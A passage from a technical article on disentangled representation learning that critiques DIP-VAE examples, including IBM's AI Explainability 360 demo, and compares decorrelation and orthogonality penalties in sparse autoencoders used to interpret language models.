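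The names suggest that several latents encode the same factor. The simulations differ only in the aircraft's initial horizontal and vertical speeds, so those two speeds and the time since impact determine each snapshot. Yet all four latents are described in terms of phases, which are stretches of time. One latent represents the final phase when negative and the early phase when positive. The four look like uncorrelated functions of time, similar to the earlier example of a position and its square. An engineer may find such a description useful, but it differs from having one latent for time and one for each speed.

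The benchmark used to check the method, a periodic flow of fluid past two plates, probably has the same feature. A periodic flow repeats a closed loop of states, and a single angle gives the position on the loop. The model used two latents, as expected if they encode the sine and cosine of that angle. Changing one while holding the other fixed would then produce states that the flow never visits.

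### IBM's explainability toolkit

AI Explainability 360 is an open-source Python toolkit from IBM for explaining data and models. It includes DIP-VAE as "DIPVAEExplainer", with a choice between a plain VAE and the two versions of the penalty. The accompanying text describes the method as a way to learn disentangled hidden factors from a large pool of unlabelled data, where each dimension ideally controls one factor or is switched off.

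The worked example trains version II with ten latents for five passes through Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. It shows one reconstruction and a grid of latent traversals for a single image. It doesn't name any of the ten dimensions, compute a score or train a plain VAE for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the penalty helps.

Its settings make it a weak illustration as well. The off-diagonal weight is 0.001, which by the earlier conversion increases the penalty on total correlation by about 0.4%, so the model should behave almost like a plain VAE. Training also stopped while the ELBO was still improving.

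The traversals run from −10 to 10 in 15 steps, but the ten values in the latent code that the example prints all lie between −1.7 and 1.3. Ten of the 15 pictures in each row use values below −4 or above 4. If a latent follows the standard Gaussian prior, only about one value in 16,000 lies that far from zero, so most of the grid shows how the decoder responds to inputs it almost never received in training.

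Anyone can change these settings, and the software does what the method requires. But users still have to get from a grid of pictures to an explanation themselves, as Luss and colleagues did when they picked out and named the latents for skin lesions by eye.

### Similar penalties in sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study language models also look for interpretable features. They use sparse autoencoders to rewrite a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands, hoping that people can interpret each feature. Some recent versions add a penalty similar to a decorrelation penalty, though it may act on something quite different.

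*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises overlap between the directions that the features add to the activations, to let someone change one feature without disturbing the others. With decoder matrix $D$, the term is the sum of squared entries in the lower triangle of $D^\top D$. This is closer to the orthogonality condition on a VAE's decoder. It isn't a covariance penalty, because two features with perpendicular directions can still switch on in exactly the same sentences. The penalty can only make the directions nearly perpendicular, because there are many more features than dimensions.

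The model most similar to DIP-VAE is the one in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, which penalises the squared distance between the features' correlation matrix and the identity. Since it has no decoder, it has no reconstruction term to discourage several features from learning the same thing, so the decorrelation penalty does this instead. The paper reports sparse, interpretable features comparable to those of standard sparse autoencoders. That result comes from the whole objective, which also rewards features for explaining the inputs and stops them from becoming constant.

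*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) tested an orthogonality penalty by removing it in experiments on a language model's unembedding matrix, which converts the model's final activations into scores for each possible next word. Neither the orthogonality penalty nor the sparsity penalty brought an obvious advantage, although the researchers kept both for their final runs. An ablation on one matrix is weak evidence about full-size models, but this direct comparison gave no sign that orthogonality made the features easier to interpret.
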